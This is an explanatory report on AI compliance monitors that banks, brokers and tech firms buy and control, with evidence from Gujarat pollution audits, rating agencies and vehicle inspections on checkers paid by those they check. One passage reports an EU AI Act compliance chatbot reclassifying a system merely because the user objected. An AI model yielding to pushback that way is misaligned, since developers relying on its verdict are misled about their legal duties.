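# AI compliance monitors bought by the firms they check: independence, strictness, logs and the regulator's role

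## What an AI compliance monitor does and who controls it

An AI compliance monitor is software that uses AI to check a firm's conduct or records against rules and to report or block suspected breaches. Banks use monitors to look for money laundering in customers' payments, brokerage firms use them to check what staff write to clients, and some technology companies now use them to check their own products before launch. Firms usually buy the monitor from a vendor, though some build their own. Either way, the firm being checked also operates the monitor, and regulators, customers and the firm's own directors have to judge how far to rely on the results.

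### Three kinds in use

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives the fullest official account of how banks find these transactions. It is part of the manual that US bank examiners use, published by the FFIEC, a council of the federal bank regulators. (BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act.) Large banks, and banks with many higher-risk customers, typically use programs that take deposits, withdrawals and transfers directly from the bank's core data system. Some of these programs apply fixed rules. Others compare an account with its own past or with a group of similar accounts, and refine the comparison as data accumulate. Only these adaptive programs really fit the name AI, but a bank has much the same control over both kinds.

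Communications screening covers what a firm's staff, and increasingly its chatbots, write to customers. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, bars its members from making false, exaggerated or promissory claims. Its current rule also requires a qualified senior employee to approve in advance most written communications that go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed letting each firm decide, in written procedures, which communications need that approval, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. The proposal was open for comment until 11 September 2026. FINRA accepts generative AI as part of a firm's supervision if the firm vets, tests and monitors it. Screening is probably still a minority use of generative AI among these firms, since FINRA's *GenAI*, a review of industry practice for 2026,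 found that the most common use was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

AI developers have started to check their own compliance this way too. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes the system at Meta, where Protti is a chief compliance and privacy officer. The company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year on new products and features. In most cases AI now does a first pass, and human experts check its accuracy and focus on novel cases. WYSU's public radio report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) says that human evaluators did almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews until shortly before it was published. EPIC, a US privacy group, points out that a 2020 Federal Trade Commission order requires Meta to assess the privacy and security risks of each new or modified product. Protti,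 who gives no error rates, reports that AI makes the reviews faster and more accurate.

Smaller developers can use cheaper tools, but most of these hardly monitor anything. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools that help developers work out their duties under the European Union's AI law. Only two used AI, and eight were questionnaires in which developers describe their own systems. The study found that the tools generally do not validate what users enter. In one exchange, a chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then moved it to the high-risk category when the user objected. The second answer may well have been better, but the chatbot gave it because the user objected, and a developer with a weaker case could object just as easily. Researchers have also begun to measure how well language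 models make these legal judgments. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared models' verdicts with violations marked by legal experts in 120 generated technical documents about fictional AI systems.

### One case, from data feed to report

Banking has the longest chain between the data and the regulator, so it is the clearest example of where a finding can change or disappear. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. They must also treat it as suspicious when a customer splits a sum to stay below that line, which is called "structuring". A customer who pays $9,400 in cash into an account on each of four days in a fortnight may be structuring.

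The monitor can check the deposits only if they reach it through a data feed, so it misses them if the bank has not connected that type of account. It compares the deposits with its rules, the account's history and similar accounts, and typically gives them a score for how suspicious the pattern looks. The bank's management sets the threshold, the score at which the monitor flags a case. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose structuring filter reacts only to daily cash above $10,000 and therefore misses deposits slightly below that amount. That bank would miss our customer's deposits even though the software would be working as its owners had set it.

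If the score reaches the threshold, the monitor produces an alert, a case flagged for human review. An investigator looks at what the bank knows about the customer. A house sale or an inheritance can explain a large unusual payment, and many alerts should end with an ordinary explanation. The investigator passes a finding to a person or committee with authority to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. FFIEC calls this decision inherently subjective and advises examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its own established process and decided against filing, unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

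The legal deadline is 30 calendar days, or 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect. It runs from when the bank, after an appropriate review, determines that the activity is suspicious, not from the alert. FFIEC asks only that the bank complete the review within a reasonable period of time. This is sensible because otherwise an alert about a legitimate deposit, such as an inheritance, would start the deadline. It also means that the bank's own staff decide when the monitor's output has legal effect.

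### An invented bank

Suppose a bank's monitor reads 1,000,000 emails and chats between staff and customers each month, and 1,000 of them break a rule, for instance by promising a guaranteed return. A missed breach is a rule-breaking message that the monitor doesn't flag, and a false alert is a flagged message that breaks no rule. If the bank lowers the threshold for flagging, the monitor catches more of the 1,000 breaches but also sends human reviewers more messages that break no rule. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Because lawful messages outnumber breaches by 999 to one, even a small error rate on the lawful ones can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

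False alerts take up employees' paid hours and irritate the sales staff whose messages the bank has held up. A missed breach costs the bank nothing until a customer complains or an inspector finds it, which may never happen. The example assumes the figure of 1,000, but a real bank would have to estimate it by reading a good sample of its unflagged messages, and it has little commercial reason to do so. Fear of fines gives the bank a reason to catch more breaches, but a fine is uncertain and comes late, while the reviewers' wages are due every month. A monitor can therefore become more lenient through a series of cost savings that each look reasonable, without anyone intending to hide anything.

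### What the firm controls

The firm selects and pays for the monitor. It can also replace the vendor, and the vendor knows this when the firm complains about too many alerts. Any buyer has these kinds of influence over a supplier, but the firm's day-to-day control of the monitor gives it three more.

A monitor's strictness settings determine what it flags. They are its scope, its rules, the instructions to the model, thresholds, exemptions and limits on alerts. FFIEC expects each bank to choose filtering criteria that suit its own risks and to be able to explain them. It also expects banks to restrict access to the system, have the compliance officer or senior management approve changes, and have someone independent validate that the system works. Apart from that validation, these safeguards rely on the bank's own staff checking one another.

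The firm also decides what data the monitor receives. Arroyave, who has operational experience in the field, wrote in a comment to FINRA on the 2026 proposal that supervision starts when a firm captures a message, well before any AI reviews it. If salespeople at the invented bank move their awkward conversations to a private messaging app, those conversations are not among the million, and the monitor's record improves.

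A firm can make a detection system ineffective without changing it, by employing too few people to review its alerts. According to FinCEN's 2012 penalty against HSBC Bank USA, quoted in training slides by the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (2018), the bank had so few investigators that thousands of alerts went unprocessed, and staff often cleared others without adequate review. The case is not evidence about AI, because HSBC relied heavily on manual transaction reviews.

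Meta built its own monitor, so it has no vendor to pay or dismiss, but its staff still choose the rules, supply the product information and act on the findings. Protti presents this as a strength, with humans, in this case Meta's employees, as the architects of the system.

There are strong reasons to let the firm control the monitor's settings. A rural savings bank and a global payments bank face different crimes, so a single official threshold would probably suit neither. The firm also stays liable. FINRA's proposal would leave members fully responsible for every communication, whether a person or a machine reviewed it. But from outside, adjustments that remove noise look the same as adjustments that remove real findings, because both reduce the number of alerts.

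### Monitors, audits and inspections

A monitor runs continuously inside the firm and checks all the data the firm connects to it. An audit is a periodic examination by an outside party, usually hired by the firm, who typically tests a sample and gives an opinion. An inspection is a visit by the regulator, and the inspector answers to a public authority and can demand records that an auditor could only request.

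In practice, each check relies on the others. Under the examination manual posted by the Florida Office of Financial Regulation, examiners generally plan their work from the bank's own risk assessment, its independent testing and the conclusions of earlier examinations. (The manual uses "independent testing" and "audit" as synonyms, which is looser than the usage above.) FFIEC then has examiners review the monitoring system itself, considering the bank's risks, transaction volume and staffing. Examiners may also test individual decisions on whether to report. But a breach the monitor missed leaves no alert or decision file, so an examiner who samples files will not find it. The examiner has to question the threshold or check the raw transactions.

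A checker is independent when its findings do not depend on what the checked firm wants them to be. Auditors have long distinguished this independence in fact from the appearance of independence, which is whether an informed outsider would believe the checker is independent. A monitor can have one without the other. If the invented bank paid a vendor for a monitor, left the strict default settings alone and acted on every alert, the findings would be independent in fact, though few outsiders would assume so. If the bank instead bought from a vendor with an impressive certificate and no other ties to the bank, but exempted its best-paid sales team from screening, the monitor would appear independent without being so. Outsiders mostly see contracts, certificates and ownership, which affect only the appearance of independence. The firm keeps the exemption list, which determines independence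 in fact, in its own records.

### The forecast of cheap compliance

These questions will matter more if AI compliance monitors become more than a sideline, as two recent forecasts suggest they will. Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will push the cost of complying so close to zero that most regulations should count as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm defines this burden as the work of complying, which includes interpreting rules, assessing risks, writing reports, and the judgment and coordination these tasks require. The definition excludes the cost of changing conduct to follow a rule, such as the real cost to a police force of having to dismantle its facial recognition system. Ohm argues that compliance work resembles the simpler end of legal work, which language models already do well, and claims, after going through the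 EU AI Act, that AI can automate each of its burdensome requirements at least in part.

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to take over many computer-based compliance tasks, from testing AI systems for safety to filing reports and corresponding with regulators. They cite estimates that financial crime compliance costs $61 billion in the United States and Canada, and that the average firm's spending on regulatory tasks is 1.34 percent of its labour costs.

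O'Keefe and Frazier disagree with Ohm on timing, pointing out that compliance is not free yet, so a forecast that it will be does little to help lawmakers decide whether to impose a costly rule today. They also expect larger costs to remain after automation than Ohm does. Ohm lists the expense of running the AI agents, rules that require people to deliberate or consult one another, and rules too ambiguous to automate. O'Keefe and Frazier point to safety testing that needs human testers, physical tasks such as guarding a data centre, and waiting periods, since software cannot shorten a legal requirement to hold back a model for six months. A shorter version of their argument, LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, adds opportunity costs, the returns a firm gives up when regulation diverts its resources from their most productive use.

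Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. O'Keefe and Frazier count the cost of re-engineering a product as a compliance cost, and Ohm does not. A waiting period also looks more like a direct legal requirement than paperwork. For the paperwork, which monitors handle, the forecasts are similar and differ mainly on timing.

US regulators are preparing to give such tools more weight. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, with comments open until 9 June. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the rules as rewarding, among other things, the effective use of AI and other advanced monitoring tools. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the programme rules as proposals in late October. Under the Federal Reserve's matching version, it says, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and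 pay less attention to isolated ones. If both changes go through, banks will rely more on software to find breaches, while supervisors will spend less time on the single cases that might reveal a badly set threshold.

O'Keefe and Frazier would give favourable treatment to firms that properly use approved tools, but not to firms that feed their tool misleading information or manipulate it into a clean result. To apply that exception, a regulator needs a way to detect such conduct from outside the firm.

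## Evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

A field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, is probably the best evidence on what happens when firms choose and pay the people who check them. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and changed the terms on which auditors served about half the factories in the study. They also measured the same pollution again, so they could catch auditors who misreported their findings.

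### The audit market in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of waste water and chimney gas, and sent a yearly report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

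The scheme had most of the safeguards that reformers usually ask for. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. If a report proved inaccurate, the regulator could withdraw the auditor's certification and void its reports on other plants.

The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Plants in the ordinary market paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. An auditor who charges less than a proper audit costs has to cut work, and the simplest way is to skip some of the samples.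 The low prices were therefore a warning sign that could be seen without testing any water.

### Four changes at once

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. They changed four things for the treated plants.

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant got, and the plant had to accept it.
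- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The money came from the study's own funds, and the sum covered the average cost of a proper audit with a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured 20% of the auditor's readings again. These back-checks were unannounced, although auditors knew the odds, and half of them took place within ten days of the audit visit.
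- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare reported with measured pollution in the ordinary market too.

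### What the auditors reported

The clearest case is suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the limit, but back-checks found that 59% of all control plants exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just under the limit, as the table shows.

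| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Treated plants | 39% | 14% |

Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors caused this bunching by making figures up, choosing values that showed compliance without standing out. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or officials had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, the back-checks would have bunched as well, and they did not. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, presumably because writing down a safe number takes less effort than documenting a very low one.

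Across all pollutants, back-checks at control plants found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported nearly 85% within them. The study's headline figure, that 29% of audits falsely reported compliance, comes from this gap of 29 percentage points. The gap was 23 points smaller in the treatment group, so auditors there were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some false reporting continued after the changes, since audit readings at treated plants still bunched under the particulate limit far more than back-check readings did.

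Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants than at control plants. The drop across all auditors was 15 points, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms ending up in the treatment group. The evidence is weaker in the smaller set of readings that have a matching back-check, where the within-firm difference points the same way but could be due to chance (p = 0.12). This result still matters most for anyone hoping to solve the problem by certifying good auditors, because the regulator had certified these firms and they reported differently depending on whether the plant had hired them.

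The treated factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found their pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers give reasons for thinking those readings are genuine.

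The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most reason to fear what the regulator would do with honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit.

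### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the four changes together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. So the experiment cannot show what would happen if a regulator changed only who pays the auditors.

Duflo and colleagues make a good argument, which their experiment did not test, that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, whatever the back-checks found. If auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing readings. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would still have a reason to skip it.

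Two patterns in the data hint at how much each part of the treatment contributed. Reported pollution at treated plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. And when the colleges began checking control plants, auditors who had recently been back-checked at one reported more accurately at control plants, apparently because they had learned that their work might be checked. Neither comparison is randomized, but both suggest that testing and rewarding accuracy produced a good part of the improvement, perhaps as much as ending payment by the plant did.

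The study has other limits. Between a quarter and a third of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest control plants were probably over-represented among them. The experiment ran for only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. They tentatively estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In January 2015 the Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

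### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies offer a closer test of the effect of payment alone. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the large ones now charge the company that issues the bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, by which time Moody's was already charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only in bonds that gave S&P a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. A general change in S&P's view of the market would not produce that pattern. However, an agency may also learn more from a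 company that pays it, so some of the higher ratings could have been better informed.

Strobl and Xia (2012) compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. S&P was more likely to rate a company higher than Egan-Jones did where the researchers judged S&P's conflict of interest to be worse, for example at companies with more short-term debt or a new chief executive. They found no sign in bond prices that investors had noticed. This account of the study comes from *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a page where Egan-Jones collects research, most of it favorable to the agency.

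Other comparisons between the same agencies give mixed results. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* attributes S&P's higher ratings partly to inflation and partly to honest differences of opinion. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither way of charging produces stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict. Investor payment doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In January 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones for material misstatements in an application to register (*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Comparing agencies mixes the effect of payment with differences in staff, methods and access to information, so studies that follow one agency as its incentives change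 give stronger evidence.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, study loans whose interest rate rises in steps as the borrower's rating falls. Under one Disney loan from 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, while a further notch down to A- could have cost about $225,000 a year. A rating should depend only on the borrower's financial health, not on these steps. But when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of 26% from the average. The result holds when they compare different periods of the same loan, so it can't be explained by borrowers picking the most generous agency at the start. It also holds after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly hide their bad news.

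After the financial crisis, the two largest rating agencies settled with the US government over inflated ratings and promised again to rate impartially, but Herpfer and Maturana found that the pattern did not weaken afterwards. The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the bias, since they charged more where the conflict was stronger and were more likely to sell those loans. The funds that later bought the loans relied most heavily on the ratings but understood the bias least, and did not demand the same compensation.

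*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) is the study most relevant to software. A CDO, or collateralised debt obligation, is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices, with the safest slice paid first. The study compares one major agency's model results for 916 CDOs with the ratings the agency gave. The model behaved much like a standard simulation. The agency then adjusted the results, and 84% of the adjustments favoured the issuer, leaving AAA slices on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. The adjustments were largest where the model supported the least AAA debt, and CDOs with larger adjustments did worse later. Manager experience and credit insurance did not explain the adjustments. Issuers also had free access to the rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating.

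Griffin and Tang did not vary who paid for the ratings, so they cannot prove that fees caused the adjustments. Efing and Hau (2014) examine the financial relationship more directly in *Structured debt ratings*, and find that agencies gave better ratings to issuers with whom they had strong business ties. Griffin and Tang show that the problem arose between the model's output and the published rating. A bank that buys an accurate monitor has a similar step, when its staff decide which alerts to close.

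### The reply from reputation

Auditors and rating agencies have long argued that their reputation is their main asset and that one more fee is not worth losing it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, formalizes this argument in a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound. It attributes distorted ratings more to regulators' practice of building ratings into their rules than to who pays.

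*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models when the threat of losing future business fails to keep a rating agency honest. The agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the rating and pays only if it wants it published. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency loses future business. It therefore inflates a rating when the fee is larger than the expected loss, which is roughly the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of the business at risk. With an invented fee of $100,000 and $1 million of future business at stake, the agency earns more by rating honestly only if the chance of exposure is above 10%.

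In this model, ratings inflation is worse in boom years, when defaults are rare and trusting investors are plentiful, and for large or repeat clients. A second agency can also make things worse, because the issuer can collect two opinions and buy only the more favorable one. Bolton and colleagues would have issuers pay before they see the rating and require agencies to disclose every rating they produce. They would also have regulators oversee the agencies' methods, since an agency that has already been paid has less reason to be careful.

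The best evidence for the reputation argument comes from Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms working for control plants. Fifteen of the 17 estimates showed under-reporting, but the firms varied widely, and the best were unbiased. Accurate auditors survived and seemed to earn more. Fees were about 12% higher at the upper quartile of accuracy than at the lower, although with only 17 firms that difference could be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firms also faced 22% fewer costly penalties, a statistically significant difference.

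The researchers' explanation is that cleaner plants paid for a trustworthy auditor to signal to the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator said the board knew which auditors were good. Reputation therefore rewarded honest auditors, but only those whose clients wanted honesty. The dirtier plants, where accurate reports mattered most, generally bought low-quality audits.

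Evidence from rating agencies also suggests that reputation disciplines a checker when outsiders have a second opinion from someone with no need to please the client. Once Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, began to cover a company, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and the market reacted more to them, according to *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014), a CFA Institute research digest. Competition can make ratings worse in Bolton and colleagues' model, but there the competitor sells to the same issuers. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies competing for the same client adjusted CDO ratings upwards beyond their own models if the competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

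### From pollution auditors to software vendors

None of these researchers studied software, and the analogy with AI monitors is closer in some respects than in others. The firm chooses, pays and can replace the vendor, as a plant in the control group could replace its auditor. A suspiciously low price is a similar warning sign in both markets. A bank that spends less on its monitor and reviewers than proper review would cost is probably leaving some material unread, and a regulator could ask about that spending without opening any files.

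The largest difference between the Gujarat auditors and AI monitors is who receives the findings. The Gujarat auditor's report went to the regulator, so only a clean plant gained from an accurate one. A monitor's alerts go first to the firm, which wants some of them because it would rather find a fraudulent salesperson before a customer sues. This should make the typical monitor more accurate than the typical Gujarat audit. The advantage shrinks if the firm buys the monitor mainly to show a regulator that it has one. FinCEN's proposal to reward banks for using AI tools could encourage such purchases, unless the reward depends on what the tools find.

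Back-checks would be easier for AI monitors than for pollution auditors in one way, because a second reviewer can read exactly the message the monitor read, provided the firm has kept it. Pollution changes from day to day, so a reading taken ten days later never tests quite the same thing. But back-checks of monitors would also be harder, because reviewers may disagree about whether a sentence is promissory in a way that laboratories do not disagree about the amount of a pollutant.

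Back-checking an AI monitor is harder because breaches are rare. More than 40% of readings at Gujarat's control plants broke the limits, so a few dozen back-checks could expose a dishonest auditor. At the invented bank of the previous section, only 1,000 of the 1,000,000 monthly messages break a rule. If the monitor catches 800, the other 200 are spread among nearly a million unflagged messages, and a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none of them. A back-checker would have to read about 50,000 messages to expect to find ten. Reading only the messages that scored just below the threshold would take far less work, but it would miss breaches that the monitor scored very low.

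For the same reason, a vendor's concern for its reputation probably protects the public less than a rating agency's does. Bond defaults are public, and anyone can look up the bond's rating. A missed breach usually stays in the bank's archive, so the chance of exposure, in Bolton and colleagues' terms, is small. A vendor with hundreds of customers has less to lose from offending one of them than a small firm that audits a few dozen plants. But the evidence on ratings suggests that agencies favour the clients who bring the most business, and a vendor that earns most of its revenue from a few large banks would have the same reason to please them.

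## What the freedom to switch vendors does to strictness

The Gujarat experiment could not separate the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. The difference matters for AI monitors because a vendor gains little by pleasing a bank that pays it but cannot dismiss it, whereas a vendor that could be dropped next quarter has to worry about how the bank will react to each new batch of alerts. A regulator that doesn't want to take over paying for monitors could still limit when and how firms replace them.

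### When leniency pays

A vendor that cares only about money will go easy on a client when:

(extra chance of losing the client by being strict) × (value of the contract) > (chance of being caught) × (loss if caught)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a bank's contract is worth $2 million to the vendor, and that a strict monitor makes the bank 20 percentage points more likely to leave than a lenient one would. Strictness then costs the vendor $400,000 on average. If someone exposes the leniency, the vendor loses $10 million in fines, lawsuits and departing customers. The expected loss from exposure is $200,000 if the chance of exposure is 2% and $500,000 if it is 5%, so leniency is more profitable only when the chance is below 4%.

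The value of the contract here means the profit the vendor would lose, which for software is probably most of the price, since serving one more client costs little. The loss if caught cannot exceed what the vendor owns. At a 5% chance of exposure, a start-up worth $3 million has an expected loss of at most $150,000, and leniency would be profitable until that chance passed 13%. The extra chance of losing the client can even be negative, because some banks want to catch dishonest salespeople and would leave a vendor that missed them. If the client cannot leave, the left side falls to zero, so even a small chance of exposure outweighs it.

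The condition leaves out the scruples of the vendor's staff and the money a vendor saves by checking less carefully. It describes a pressure on checkers, and only field evidence can show how often they give in to it.

### Vehicle inspections

Drivers pay for a compulsory vehicle inspection whether or not the station has competitors. When a second station opens nearby, they pay as before but can now go elsewhere, so these markets come close to isolating the effect of the threat to leave.

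In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used the fact that Chile's government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each town. It awards concessions, usually for ten years, to the lowest qualified bidder, whose bid caps the price. Stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise. Between 2015 and 2024 the government let additional companies into 13 local markets. The researchers tracked cars by their licence plates through more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, so a change in the mix of cars could not explain a change in the results.

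At the stations already in business, the chance that a car passed its whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. The rise began about six months before the newcomer opened, apparently because the existing stations were already building a reputation for easy passes. Most of the change came when a market went from one company to two, and further entrants added little. The estimates are smaller and noisier if they don't account for each station's long-run trend, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers also found about 20% more fine particles in the air after a competitor entered, an effect that faded after two years. This finding deserves less weight because it rests on only seven markets that gained a competitor.

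This leniency is odd, because the stations in a town share a fixed number of drivers and would all earn more if they all stayed strict. Barahona and colleagues explain it with a model of two stations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town has 90 drivers who each pay $20 per inspection, and that a lenient station beside a strict one attracts 60 of them. Suppose also that the risk of punishment costs a lenient station an average of $6 per car.

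| One station's earnings | Rival is strict | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| If it is strict | $900 | $600 |
| If it is lenient | $840 | $630 |

A station does better by matching its rival's strictness, even though both earn $630 instead of $900 when both are lenient. The same penalty is therefore enough to keep a station strict when its rival is strict, but too small when its rival is lenient. For AI monitors, the extra chance of losing a client in the condition above depends on what the client could get elsewhere, so one lenient vendor can change how much all the others risk by being strict.

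New York's market is far more crowded. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, and most stations also earn money from repairs and other services. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points from an average of 93%, which means passing roughly one more of every hundred cars that should fail.

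The effect is small, but it appears where stations have reason to fear losing customers. Some stations test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a city or a utility, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby. Owners of luxury cars switch stations less often, and competition did not raise pass rates for their cars. Newly opened stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones, which supports the worry about start-ups with little to lose. The chance of being caught was also low. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together under 2% of stations.

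Barahona and colleagues argue that the New York effect is small because leniency there was already common, so adding one more rival changed little. They tested this by applying a version of the New York method to Santiago, Chile, where many stations compete. They found almost no effect, although other evidence, such as emissions readings that cluster just below the limit, points to misreporting in the city. Similarly, if every bank can already choose among several AI monitor vendors, a regulator that compares banks with more and fewer choices might find no difference and wrongly conclude that all the vendors are strict.

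New York's stations had repair work to protect. Sweden has tried to remove that motive for leniency. It ended its state monopoly on inspections in 2010 and lets stations compete on price, but bars them from any other business. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million Swedish inspections from 2010 to 2015 and still found that stations with more competitors passed more cars. In the version in Habte's doctoral thesis, *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), the effect is about 0.4 percentage points for each additional rival. A rule that vendors may sell only monitoring would therefore probably help less than it might seem.

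Tightening the official standard may not help much either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state lowered its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles that should have been newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The comparison with monitors is imperfect, because a driver can easily try another station next year, while a bank that changes vendors has to connect new software to its records and retrain its reviewers. A bank's threat to leave is therefore less credible, though far more money depends on it. The bank also stays liable for breaches that the monitor misses, whereas a driver hardly suffers from the car's exhaust. Safety checks are a closer parallel here, since a driver has good reason to want to know about bad brakes. Yet in Chile pass rates rose about as much for safety as for emissions. Accidents did not increase, and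 the researchers suggest that drivers may have learned of the faults anyway and repaired them later or driven more carefully. A bank might likewise want to know about its breaches but prefer that they stay off the official record.

### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping is when a company changes auditors, or threatens to, to get a more favourable finding. Company audits resemble AI monitoring more closely than car inspections do, because in both the client is a firm, the contract is large and managers must decide to switch.

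In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) studied UK companies that kept their auditors as well as those that switched. Lennox predicted which opinion each company would have received if it had stayed and if it had switched, and found that the difference explained which it did. Early American studies had concluded that opinion-shopping was futile, because a new auditor's first opinion was generally no more favourable than the old auditor's last one. Lennox rejected this comparison because a company in growing trouble might get a bad opinion from its new auditor and still have avoided a worse one from the old.

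Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. The suspect dismissals came later in the reporting period, when managers could better guess what the old auditor would write and the new one had less time to find problems. Audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit, were less likely to approve them. Independent members also left more often after their committee had disapproved, because they resigned or managers removed them. Lennox inferred the motive from predicted opinions, so the estimate doesn't show that any particular company shopped for an opinion.

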